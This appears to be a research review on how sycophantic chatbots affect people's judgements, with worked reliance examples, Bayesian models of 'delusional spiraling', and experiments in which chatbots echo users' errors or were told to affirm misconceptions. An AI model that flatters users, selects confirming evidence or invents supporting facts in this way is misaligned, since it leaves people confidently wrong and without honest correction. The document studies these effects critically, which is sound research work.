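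Researchers differ on how to classify a wrong answer that the AI confirms and the person keeps. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes. This event is over-reliance under the traditional scheme, "detrimental reliance" under a scheme concerned with how far technology dominates its users, and not applicable under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues', and two used the third. So the same sycophantic chatbot could be scored as causing a great deal of over-reliance or none, depending on which scheme the researcher picked.

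Schemmer and colleagues' reasoning for excluding agreements is sound for their program, which agreed with people only by coincidence. But when a chatbot agrees because of what the person said, excluding agreements removes exactly the cases where sycophancy occurs.

Partial sycophancy can even move a measure in the wrong direction. Suppose the pathologist mentions the 30% estimate, and a chatbot that would otherwise have said 50% says 32%. The pathologist moves to 31%. The weight of advice is now 0.5, twice what it was before, although the estimate has barely changed and, if 50% was right, is worse than it would have been had the chatbot said 50%.

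For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which teams of experienced players each worked with two AI agents. On some questions, the team agreed on a first answer, saw both agents' answers, and then gave a final one. Accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers. Teams rarely passed up an agent's right answer (3.9%) or dropped their own right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). But when one agent endorsed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to take the right answer 64.5% of the time.

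The endorsement doesn't account for all of that jump. On about half the questions, the teams had no first answer or no confidence in it, so they had little to give up by switching. When an agent shares a team's wrong answer, the team has at least a definite answer, and probably a tempting one. Still, Gor and colleagues could observe the failure only because a second agent had given the right answer. With a single chatbot that agreed with the team, the same mistake would have counted as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

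### A worked example

An invented example shows how much this can matter. People answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help, and the following quantities describe them:

- p is the share of users who start right.
- a1 is the model's accuracy when the user starts right, and a0 its accuracy when the user starts wrong.
- r is the chance that a user keeps a right answer against wrong advice.
- s is the chance that a user adopts right advice after starting wrong.

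Users keep any answer the model confirms. Then

joint accuracy = p[a1 + (1 − a1)r] + (1 − p)a0·s.

The first part covers users who start right. They stay right if the model agrees, and with probability r if it doesn't. The second part covers users who start wrong. They end up right only if the model is right (probability a0) and they accept its answer (probability s). Schemmer and colleagues' two rates are s and r. In this example, both are 0.6.

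We can compare two models, one independent and one sycophantic. The independent model's answers don't depend on the user's view, so it is right 80% of the time whether the user is right or wrong (a1 = a0 = 0.8). The sycophantic model's answers shift toward the user's view, so it is right 98% of the time when the user is right and 53% when the user is wrong.

| Users who start right | Independent model alone | Sycophantic model alone | Pair with the independent model | Pair with the sycophantic model |
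|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| 90% | 80% | 93.5% | 87.6% | 92.5% |

The sycophantic model's accuracy depends on how often its users are right. The same model is right two thirds of the time among people who are mostly wrong and 93.5% of the time among people who are mostly right. A developer who tested it on messages from users who were right 60% of the time would report 80% accuracy and rank it equal to the independent model.

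The pairs, however, are not level. When 60% of users start right, the sycophantic pair trails by about two points. Here is where the errors fall, per 1,000 questions:

| When 60% of users start right | Independent model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | 80 | 188 |
| Right answers dropped for wrong advice (over-reliance) | 48 | 5 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 128 | 85 |
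| All wrong final judgements | 256 | 278 |
| Answers changed after advice | 240 | 132 |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |

Going by the usual measures, the sycophantic model looks fine or better. Over-reliance nearly vanishes, under-reliance falls by a third, and people change their answers about half as often, which could pass for independence of mind. Schemmer and colleagues' rates are identical for both models. The damage is all in the top row, the one those rates leave out. (How much of it to blame on the model and how much on the user is another matter.)

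Why should two equally accurate models produce different results? The sycophantic one has moved some of its right answers from people who needed them to people who already had them. In this example the transfer covers 10.8% of all questions. Each right answer that moves away from a wrong user loses a rescue with probability s, and each one that goes to a right user prevents a wrong turn with probability 1 − r. So, at equal accuracy,

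gap between the pairs = share of right answers moved × (r + s − 1).

That is 0.108 × 0.2, or 2.2 points. r + s − 1 is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. If they follow both equally often, it is zero, the gap disappears, and joint accuracy does not depend on which users get the right answers. It was nearly zero, at 0.01, for the hotel participants who saw plain verdicts. Sycophancy of this kind therefore lowers joint accuracy most among people who are good at telling sound advice from unsound, because they would have used the correction.

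The pair scores higher with the independent model when fewer than about 69% of users start right, and higher with the sycophantic model above that. Just below that threshold, the more accurate model produces the lower-scoring pair. When 65% of users start right, the sycophantic model is right 82% of the time and the independent one 80%, but the pair scores 75.6% with the sycophantic model and 76.6% with the independent one.

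At 90% the independent model actually makes its users worse than they would have been alone. It rescues 4.8% of their answers and talks them out of 7.2%. The sycophantic model rescues only 3.2% but talks them out of just 0.7%. Agreement can help a person who is usually right, then, mainly by sparing them bad objections. (This counts all errors as equally costly, which they often aren't.)

### How far to trust the example

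The formula assumes that people always keep a confirmed answer. Wies and colleagues' skin-lesion data can test this assumption because they include all four cases. The physicians' first answers were right 66% of the time, and the AI's were right 80%. Putting their actual rates into the formula gives a joint accuracy of 75.2%, but the physicians scored 72.6%. The formula's result is 2.6 points too high because some physicians dropped right diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, and fewer dropped wrong diagnoses that it had confirmed.

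In the same data, the skin AI was right in 85.4% of the cases that the physicians had got right and 70.5% of those they had got wrong, so a1 and a0 differed by about 15 points even though the AI never saw the physicians' answers. A difference between a1 and a0 therefore doesn't by itself show sycophancy. The researcher also has to ask the same model the same questions without the user's view and see whether the difference shrinks.

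There is evidence that users' mistakes get into chatbots' advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then worked with an assistant. Those whose first rankings had more wrong items got recommendations with more wrong items (p = 0.015). The larger the share of a person's errors that the assistant repeated, the worse that person's final ranking. Overlap alone between the person's ranking and the advice had no significant effect on the final result, which fits the view that agreement hurts when it repeats an error.

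The shakiest assumption is that r and s are the same for both models. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes a model of user behavior in which they would differ. In it, people who feel confident ignore the AI, while people who don't feel confident follow it with a probability equal to how often it has agreed with them when they were confident. Agreement therefore makes people more likely to follow the AI on questions where they need help. If that is right, the sycophantic model in the example would have a higher s. With 60% of users starting right, raising s from 0.6 to about 0.7 for that model alone would be enough to close the gap.

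Amin and colleagues propose an assistant that switches between an agreeable model for questions where the user is confident and a corrective one elsewhere. They report gains of up to 9% in team accuracy over a standard AI, in simulations and on a test built from real people's accuracy and confidence. But in their model a confident person never listens to the assistant, so agreeing with one does no harm. Real people who are confident and wrong do sometimes change their minds, and an assistant built this way would not try to correct them. Estimating r and s separately for each model would test whether these rates really change with agreement.

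### Compared with what?

Whether the sycophantic model in the example does harm depends on what it replaces. When 60% of users start right, they score 12 points higher with it than alone, but two points lower than they would with the independent model. A study with only one of these comparison groups will miss the other difference.

A no-AI control shows whether people should be using the model for the task at all. Few studies have one: Raees and Papangelis count about five of 22 that measured accuracy with advice against accuracy without it. The control can mean working unaided, or working with whatever people would otherwise use, as in Bean and colleagues' medical study. Their version suits a decision about whether to release a product. (The "control" in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was something else again, a group that got advice without the highlighted words.)

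For errors that the AI confirms, the control group also has to answer twice. People change their minds on a second look even without advice, and in the quiz tournament teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor their agents had it at first. Gor and colleagues say that recording the first answer isolates the causal effect of the AI, but every team that conferred a second time had seen the AI's answers, so part of the gain may come from the extra thought. The physicians in the skin data kept 87% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI confirmed. The confirmation had little effect if they would have kept 80% of them on a second look alone, but a large effect if they would have kept only 50%, and we can't tell from those data which is closer to the truth.

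*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* uses unassisted people in roughly this way. In that 2026 study, people reviewed court cases that the defendant had not answered, some with an AI's recommendations and some without. The study counted over-reliance only where an assisted reviewer followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same point right, which excludes errors that people would have made without the AI. It found some over-reliance on each legal requirement, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

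A no-AI group can also keep a researcher from attributing errors to the AI that people would have made anyway because the questions were hard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. But when one form of help showed people the AI's top two answers, they did no worse than an unassisted group on the questions the AI got wrong (5.3 points better, which could be chance) and 17.4 points better on those it got right. Many of the people who adopted a wrong answer from the AI would presumably have given another wrong answer without it.

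And it can show that a vivid difference between advisers changes nothing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) let people discuss a donation with a language model, with another person, or with nobody. They judged the models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and thought advisers less manipulative the more sycophantic they were. Their final donations did not differ from those of people who had no advice. Without the last group, the equal donations after human and AI advice could have meant that both kinds of adviser were equally persuasive. (A donation has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement suffered.)

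Comparing a sycophantic model with an ordinary one shows only how the extra sycophancy affects people who would use a chatbot anyway. Naveed and Fain used their baseline assistant to make this comparison. But nobody in their study revised the emails without an assistant, so the improvement between drafts may come partly from the assistants and partly from having a second try.

A corrective model is included to show what people could gain from less agreement. If it is the only comparison, a difference might mean that the sycophantic model misled people or that the corrective one was unusually helpful. A corrective model can also disagree too much. Suppose the worked example also had a contrarian model that is right 70% of the time when the user is right and 95% when the user is wrong. When 60% of users start right, it is 80% accurate like the other two models, and its pair does best of the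 three, at 75.6%. When 90% start right, its pair scores 84.9%, which is the worst of the three and about five points below what those users would score alone. The corrective model therefore shouldn't be treated as the ideal. A study with enough resources should compare sycophantic, ordinary and corrective models.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

Joint accuracy still misses changes in the person's confidence. When the model confirms an answer, the person keeps it and becomes more confident in it. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' symptom experiment, confidence rose by about a point on a seven-point scale after meaningless agreement. A person who is surer of a wrong diagnosis is presumably less likely to look it up or ask a doctor, but their accuracy on the question is unchanged.

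One remedy is to ask people how likely they are to be right, before and after the advice, and compute a Brier score each time. This is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose 60% of a group is right and everybody says "60% sure", which gives a score of 0.24. A model then agrees with all of them, nobody changes their answer, and everybody says "80% sure". Joint accuracy is still 60%, but the Brier score has worsened to 0.28. Schemmer and colleagues instead collected confidence ratings from 1 to 7 before and after each piece of advice. Such ratings show that confidence moved, but not whether it moved too far.

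The first confidence rating is also useful because r and s depend on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models changed people's beliefs 89% of the time when people started with low confidence and 44% of the time when they started with high confidence. These were separate experiments, so confidence may not explain the entire difference, but a gap that size could easily hide the effect of sycophancy. If the people who get the sycophantic model start out more confident, they will look more stubborn, and a researcher who hasn't recorded confidence may attribute this to the model.

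### Can simulated users replace people?

These measurements require many participants, and measuring confirmed errors requires the most, since only people who are wrong at the start can have an error confirmed. One shortcut is to have another language model play the user. Hu's bachelor's thesis, *When AI Flatters Too Much* (2026), used this method in a sycophancy experiment, with 128 simulated young adults talking to a flattering or a neutral model. The simulated users found the flattering model more trustworthy, but it didn't change their opinions significantly more than the neutral model did. Hu rightly warns that the results are exploratory and aren't direct evidence about human behaviour.

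Several teams have checked simulated users against real ones, with mostly discouraging results. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) comes closest to the present problem. It builds on an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident openings 83 to 90% of the time, depending on the topic, and on the most hesitant ones 6 to 15% of the time. The simulated users varied widely. One small model never relied on the answer, while another relied on even the hesitant openings at least 66% of the time. The best model missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average, and it predicted differences between topics less accurately than a rule that assumed there were none. These were openly available models from 2024,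 so newer ones may do better.

Greater capability may not be enough to make a simulated user realistic, however. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and most general-purpose models were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details up front and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

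The choice of simulator matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model playing the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 31% of real Americans on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and with 39% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. The average gap between simulated and real success was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

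Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also varied less than real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical scenario, ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one. The worked example needs variation like that of real people because p, r and s are rates between 0 and 1, and a simulator that always does the same thing can't estimate them.

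Simulated users pose a particular problem in studies of deference because they are language models, which tend to give in when challenged. When a simulated user drops a right answer because a chatbot objected, the researcher has measured how readily one model defers to another and has learned little about r for humans.

Better instructions can make simulated users somewhat more realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave its simulated users profiles with over 25 attributes, such as message length and how they ask for clarification, which brought their ratings of assistants closer to those of real users. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human while the overall match fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of systems, then having people do a smaller set of tasks and reporting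 whether the ranking holds.

A simulator can help measure a1 and a0 from the worked example. These depend on how the model replies to a user who is right or wrong, and a simulator only has to write the sort of message such a user would send. The researcher needs people to measure p, r and s.

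## What theory predicts when a person learns from an advisor who agrees

The worked example covered one question and one reply. Conversations are usually longer, and the person learns from several replies while telling the model more about what they already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked how this affects someone who reasons flawlessly but assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. They concluded that this person becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

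### Examples chosen to fit a guess

The argument starts with a person who has seen some data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). The person picks one explanation, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. (In the mathematics they pick at random in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 60% sure of an explanation names it 60% of the time.) The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, and the person updates by Bayes' rule:

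p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An explanation gains ground if it made the example more likely than its rivals did.

Whether this brings the person closer to the truth depends on where d₁ came from. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its examples from the process that really generates them. As these accumulate, the person comes to favour the explanation that predicts them best, and if the true explanation is among those they are considering, its probability approaches 1. A sycophantic chatbot draws from p(d | h*) instead, so it shows the person what the world would look like if they were right. The person updates their beliefs in the same way as before, but the reasoning is now circular because the examples were generated by assuming h*.

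In an invented example, a shop manager is 60% sure that 80% of complaints are about late delivery and 20% are about faulty goods, and thinks that otherwise the proportions are reversed. In fact they are reversed. The manager mentions the delivery theory to an assistant and asks to see some complaints. A delivery complaint is four times as likely if the theory is true, so seeing one raises the manager's confidence in the theory from 60% to 86%. Seeing one complaint about faulty goods instead would lower it to 27%.

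If the assistant picks five complaints at random, typically four will be about faulty goods, and the manager's belief in the delivery theory drops to 2%. If it picks complaints to fit the theory, typically four will be about delivery, and the manager's belief rises to 99%, even though the manager does the arithmetic correctly in both cases.

Suppose a large number of managers all start at 60%, so that 60% of them name the delivery theory and 40% name faulty goods. Each then sees one complaint picked to fit what they said. On average, those who named the delivery theory now believe it at 74%, and those who named faulty goods believe the delivery theory at 39%. The average across all of them is still exactly 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, so whatever the real cause of the complaints, a population of such people gets no closer to the truth on average, while each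 member becomes more confident in the explanation they named.

The flat average depends on people naming explanations in proportion to their beliefs, but real people may be more likely to name their favourite. If every manager named their favourite, they would all name the delivery theory, and their average belief in it would rise to 74%. A group whose favourite explanation is wrong would then move away from the truth.

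The mistake is in the term p(d₁ | h). If the manager had known that the assistant picks complaints to match whatever theory it hears, the manager would have considered a delivery complaint equally likely whichever theory was true. The term would have cancelled, and the manager would have stayed at 60%.

### A number puzzle with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 1960 study. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find it. He answered only yes or no. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would tend to try 8-10-12, hear yes, and become more confident in a rule that was too narrow. Only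 six people got the rule right on their first announcement, and they had made far more use of triples that broke their own guess.

In the new version, a chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, supplied the triples, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants all saw 2-4-6 first, stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Then the chatbot showed another triple and they answered again, for three rounds in all. The five groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions.

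| What the chatbot was told to do | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the person guesses | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that break the guess (such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two") | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking, with no instruction about which triples to show | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fit the guess (such as 8-10-12) | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no instruction about which triples to show | 5.9% |

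People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the unmodified chatbot. Between the first round and the last, confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random group and by 20.6 in the group whose chatbot was meant to disprove their guesses. It rose by 9.5 points in the group whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses and by 5.4 in the group with the unmodified one.

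Most people in every group finished with the wrong rule, so joint accuracy captures only part of the difference between groups. The 70% of the random group who failed had at least seen evidence that their rule might be wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

People who saw random triples also did about twice as well as people who saw triples picked to contradict them. A likely reason is that a contradicting triple such as 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers that increase", so the person can slightly revise the old guess. A random list can rule out several wrong guesses at once. The contradicting chatbot's examples depend on what the person said, just as the sycophantic chatbot's do, which is another reason not to treat a corrective model as the ideal.

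Some of the comparisons are weaker than the main result. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots (p = 0.143), and the unmodified chatbot's rate was lower than the disconfirming one's with only borderline significance (p = 0.043, one-sided). Batista and Griffiths call the unmodified chatbot statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points either way, which is twice the unmodified chatbot's discovery rate. The evidence for equivalence in confidence is more convincing.

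More people also dropped out of the random group, perhaps because random triples were frustrating. In that group 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This difference can't explain away the main result. Even if 16% of the random group had also given no final rule, and all of them would have been wrong, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

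It is less clear that the unmodified chatbot was sycophantic. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models play Wason's game as the guesser, and found that they also tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess. Instructions to consider counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. So the unmodified chatbot may have shown confirming triples because models tend to check guesses that way, and not because training rewarded agreement with users. Batista and Griffiths add that it may have interpreted a request for help as a request for verification. The effect on the person would be the same whatever the cause. A test for praise or false statements would have missed this behavior, since a triple like 8-10-12 does satisfy the hidden rule.

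### What the puzzle leaves out

The task took a median of 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10, and participants had no attachment to a theory about even numbers. They saw only two triples after the first. Unlike Wason's participants, they could not propose their own triples, and they could not ask the chatbot what would prove them wrong.

The rule also suits the argument unusually well. The guesses that 2-4-6 suggests are mostly narrower versions of the true rule, so the chatbot can always find a triple that fits both the guess and the true rule. Many everyday mistakes can't be confirmed with true examples. If someone wrongly believes that a shop opens on Sundays, a model would have to say something false to confirm that belief. The theory covers this case, because an example drawn from p(d | h*) need not be true, but the experiment tested only the selection of true examples.

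The experiment also had no control condition without AI. It shows that people did worse with the unmodified chatbot than with unbiased examples, but not whether they would have done better alone.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) simulates much longer exchanges to explain reports of people becoming dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot.

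Their simulated user is unsure between two states of the world, for example that vaccines are safe (the truth) or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each of the 100 rounds goes as follows:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing it in line with their current belief.
2. The world produces two facts, which only the chatbot sees. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
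3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule and the next round begins.

The chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of anything in particular. It only supports whatever the user said last.

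Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic delusional spiral" when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each report raises or lowers the odds of the falsehood by a factor of 1.5, so a user who trusts the reports reaches that threshold once those for the falsehood outnumber those against it by 12. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), bad luck produces a spiral in under 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that always validates (π = 1), half of conversations end in one. The user voices a view more or less at random, and the chatbot's support makes them more likely to voice it again, until they are certain of one view or the other. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot, across 10,000 simulated conversations for each setting.

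To test whether agreement, rather than false information in general, caused the spirals, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims unrelated to the user's view. This chatbot caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero. Random falsehoods don't build on each other as the sycophantic chatbot's do, because they don't depend on the user's growing conviction.

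Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which of its two facts to report. When the user voices the false view, both facts favour the truth 36% of the time, so a truthful sycophant can report a fact that supports the falsehood in the other 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. The simulations used two facts for convenience. With ten, by the same arithmetic, a supporting fact would be available more than 99% of the time. Most real controversies involve many facts, so truthfulness may protect people less than the simulations suggest.

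### Whether knowing about it helps

The naive users described so far assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Chandra and colleagues then simulated informed users, who know exactly how the chatbot picks its reports when it is sycophantic, but not how often it is sycophantic. These users start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimate π and the truth together as the conversation proceeds.

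When users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, the rate of spirals fell from as much as 50% to around 1%. It was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upward because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easier to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth was harder to detect than one that made things up, and it misled informed users more often.

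The rate stays so low for a mathematical reason. Someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence reaches them can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. If it happened more often, more than 1% of the beliefs they held with 99% confidence would be false. "Even in ideal Bayesians" is therefore true of both kinds of user, but the effect is large only for the naive ones, who reason ideally from a wrong picture of the chatbot. Both this result and Batista and Griffiths' depend on assuming that the user has that wrong picture.

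Chandra and colleagues warn that if a billion people use chatbots, even a small increase in the rate could affect a great many of them. The arithmetic is right, but the researchers chose plausible settings for their simulation, so multiplying its percentages by a real number of users would not reliably estimate how many people are affected.

Avoiding delusion is also a low bar, because a user can do it without learning the truth. An informed user who meets a very sycophantic chatbot learns to discount what it says, so their belief stays near 50% and they are at little risk of a confident mistake.

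For measurement, the comparison between naive and informed users matters more than the rate at which either group is misled. In these simulations, π is a property of the chatbot alone, so a researcher could estimate it without any users. But a chatbot with π = 1 misleads half of its naive users and hardly any of its informed ones. Among informed users, a moderately sycophantic chatbot can even do more damage than an extremely sycophantic one, in which case ranking chatbots by π would order them incorrectly by harm. These results fit the weak form of the claim, in which the model is sycophantic by itself and the harm depends on who is using it.

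Real people who know about sycophancy may not behave like the informed users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot, and they rated it as slightly less objective than people without a banner did. But it had no reliable effect on how far they thought themselves in the right, or on their willingness to repair the relationship. (A small benefit remains possible. The estimate for feeling in the right was a reduction of 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03.)

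Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood. The simulations suggest another difficulty. An informed user knows how the chatbot would have replied to the opposite view, and can work out how informative each reply is. The banner warns people that some replies may be uninformative, but doesn't identify which ones.

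### How much independent information real models supply

Together the two papers dispose of the idea that only gullible or biased people can come to harm from an agreeable model. A person can do everything right with the evidence in front of them and still end up confidently wrong. It is fair to object that trusting the chatbot to be impartial is itself a mistake. But it is an understandable one. People commonly treat selected evidence as though it were a random sample unless they know exactly how the selection works, and a chatbot's user never sees the examples it left out. In the symptom experiment, people gained confidence from a voice that agreed on a fixed script. (If such a user is blameless, that presumably puts more of the responsibility on the model and its developer.)

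It is unclear how often real conversations resemble the theory, because in both papers all the new evidence comes through the chatbot. Suppose the shop manager also opens one complaint at random for each one the assistant picks. The random and chosen complaints then shift the manager's belief equally in opposite directions, so on average it stays near 60%. With two random complaints for every chosen one, the manager gradually discovers the truth. The assistant could even supply the random complaints itself while still praising the delivery theory.

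The important quantity is therefore how much a model's replies would have differed if the user had said the opposite, and existing sycophancy scores are a poor guide to it. Chandra and colleagues use SycEval to estimate π, the probability that a reply serves only to validate the user, and suggest a rough figure of 50 to 70% for leading models. But SycEval's total includes sound corrections. Batista and Griffiths cite that total as 58.2%, of which only 14.7 percentage points are changes from right to wrong. Even those changes followed deliberate challenges to the model's answer, which a user may never make.

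A model can also agree with someone and still tell them something they hadn't considered. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that a measurably sycophantic model, on average, moved people away from their first leanings.

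## Experiments on tasks and decisions, most with a right answer

That result seems to conflict with P5's wasted session, mostly because the two chatbots differed in how agreeable they were and the researchers compared them with different things. In both experiments, people told a chatbot what they were thinking, and it tended to agree with them. Novices in P5's experiment ended up chasing faults that weren't there, while people in the other experiment gave slightly better answers than they would have given alone.

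### A chatbot that never corrects, and one that does

Bo and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4.1, one corrective and one sycophantic, and had an intermediate model read every message first. This model had lists of the planted faults and of wrong ideas students were likely to have. It wrote notes on what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand, and passed them to the chatbot that would reply. The notes alone were enough to make GPT-4.1 correct the student, so the corrective chatbot needed no further instructions. The sycophantic chatbot got the same notes and instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if flawed, to suggest solutions that fitted those beliefs, and never to hint at a better answer.

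Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the corrective chatbot worked from the notes of a model that had seen the solutions, though it never saw them itself. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy.

Before the experiment, the researchers compared the two chatbots on 80 messages that contained a misconception. A judging model rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of cases and the corrective one more accurate in 68%. On 80 open-ended questions with no misconception, neither difference was significant. The two chatbots had also behaved alike in pilot sessions, where students made requests like "tell me what's wrong with the code" that revealed little of what they believed. The researchers therefore had students write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from these. A habit of asking open questions would presumably have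 protected these students from the chatbot's sycophancy with no downside.

Each of the 24 students used one chatbot on the wine program and the other on the income program, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers scored the repaired programs on new data with the F1 score, which measures how well a program finds the cases it should without flagging others by mistake. On their scale, 0% is the program as the students received it and 100% is the program with all four faults fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003), and the 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The results varied so widely that some students with the sycophantic chatbot must have made their program worse.

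The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after, from −100 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). Their confidence shifted significantly toward the right answers with the corrective chatbot, but not with the sycophantic one. The difference was mainly in beliefs that started out wrong, which the corrective chatbot weakened or reversed (p = 0.028) and the sycophantic one left roughly unchanged (p = 0.77). The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

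Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, which is a little stronger than their data support. Sycophancy deprived students of a correction, and their misconceptions survived, but there is no clear sign that students came to hold them more firmly.

The most striking figure in the study is that over-reliance took up 47.4% of the sessions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. The paper's opening summary calls these percentages of interactions, but they are percentages of time. Two researchers split each session into stretches with a single goal, then labelled each stretch by whether the student had followed good advice, followed bad advice, ignored it, or only asked about a concept. A student who pursued one bad idea for twelve minutes therefore adds as much to the total as a student who pursued six bad ideas for two minutes each.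 The figure doesn't mean that students followed 47% of the chatbot's bad suggestions. (One of the two researchers had also built the chatbots and run the sessions, and so could tell which was which. The program scores don't depend on anyone's labels.)

The students behaved much the same with both chatbots. They put misconceptions to them at similar rates (p = 0.52) and relied on the advice in a similar share of stretches (p = 0.83). But the sycophantic instructions made the advice worse. In the terms of the worked example, they lowered a0, the model's accuracy when the user starts wrong. Students apparently followed advice that echoed a mistake about as readily as advice that corrected one, which gives some support to the example's weakest assumption.

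### Mistakes that come back as advice

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, users' mistakes got into GPT-4o's advice even though nobody told the model to agree. The 60 participants were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. For each of four survival scenarios, they ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. The researchers scored every ranking against an expert ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top places. GPT-4o did not have the expert ranking, so it couldn't recite it.

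The average first ranking contained 2.2 wrong items. If one person's first ranking scored 0.1 higher than another's, the advice they got scored about 0.05 higher, and their final ranking about 0.04 higher. So the gap between good and bad starters shrank by more than half, but it didn't close. (Some of the shrinking would happen on any second attempt, with or without a chatbot.)

The researchers could also trace individual errors. When GPT-4o repeated all of a person's wrong items, the final ranking scored about 0.09 lower than when it repeated none, after controlling for the overall overlap between the two lists. They report a stronger link between repeated errors and bad advice, but that link is nearly true by definition, since a list with wrong items scores lower wherever the items came from.

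It is uncertain how much of this was deference. GPT-4o never ranked the items without a user, so we don't know which mistakes it would have made on its own. The analysis linking first rankings to the quality of advice also did not adjust for the scenario, and a hard scenario could have misled both the person and the model. The researchers suggest another possible explanation, that language models tend to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, though it makes little difference to the person why the model repeated their mistake.

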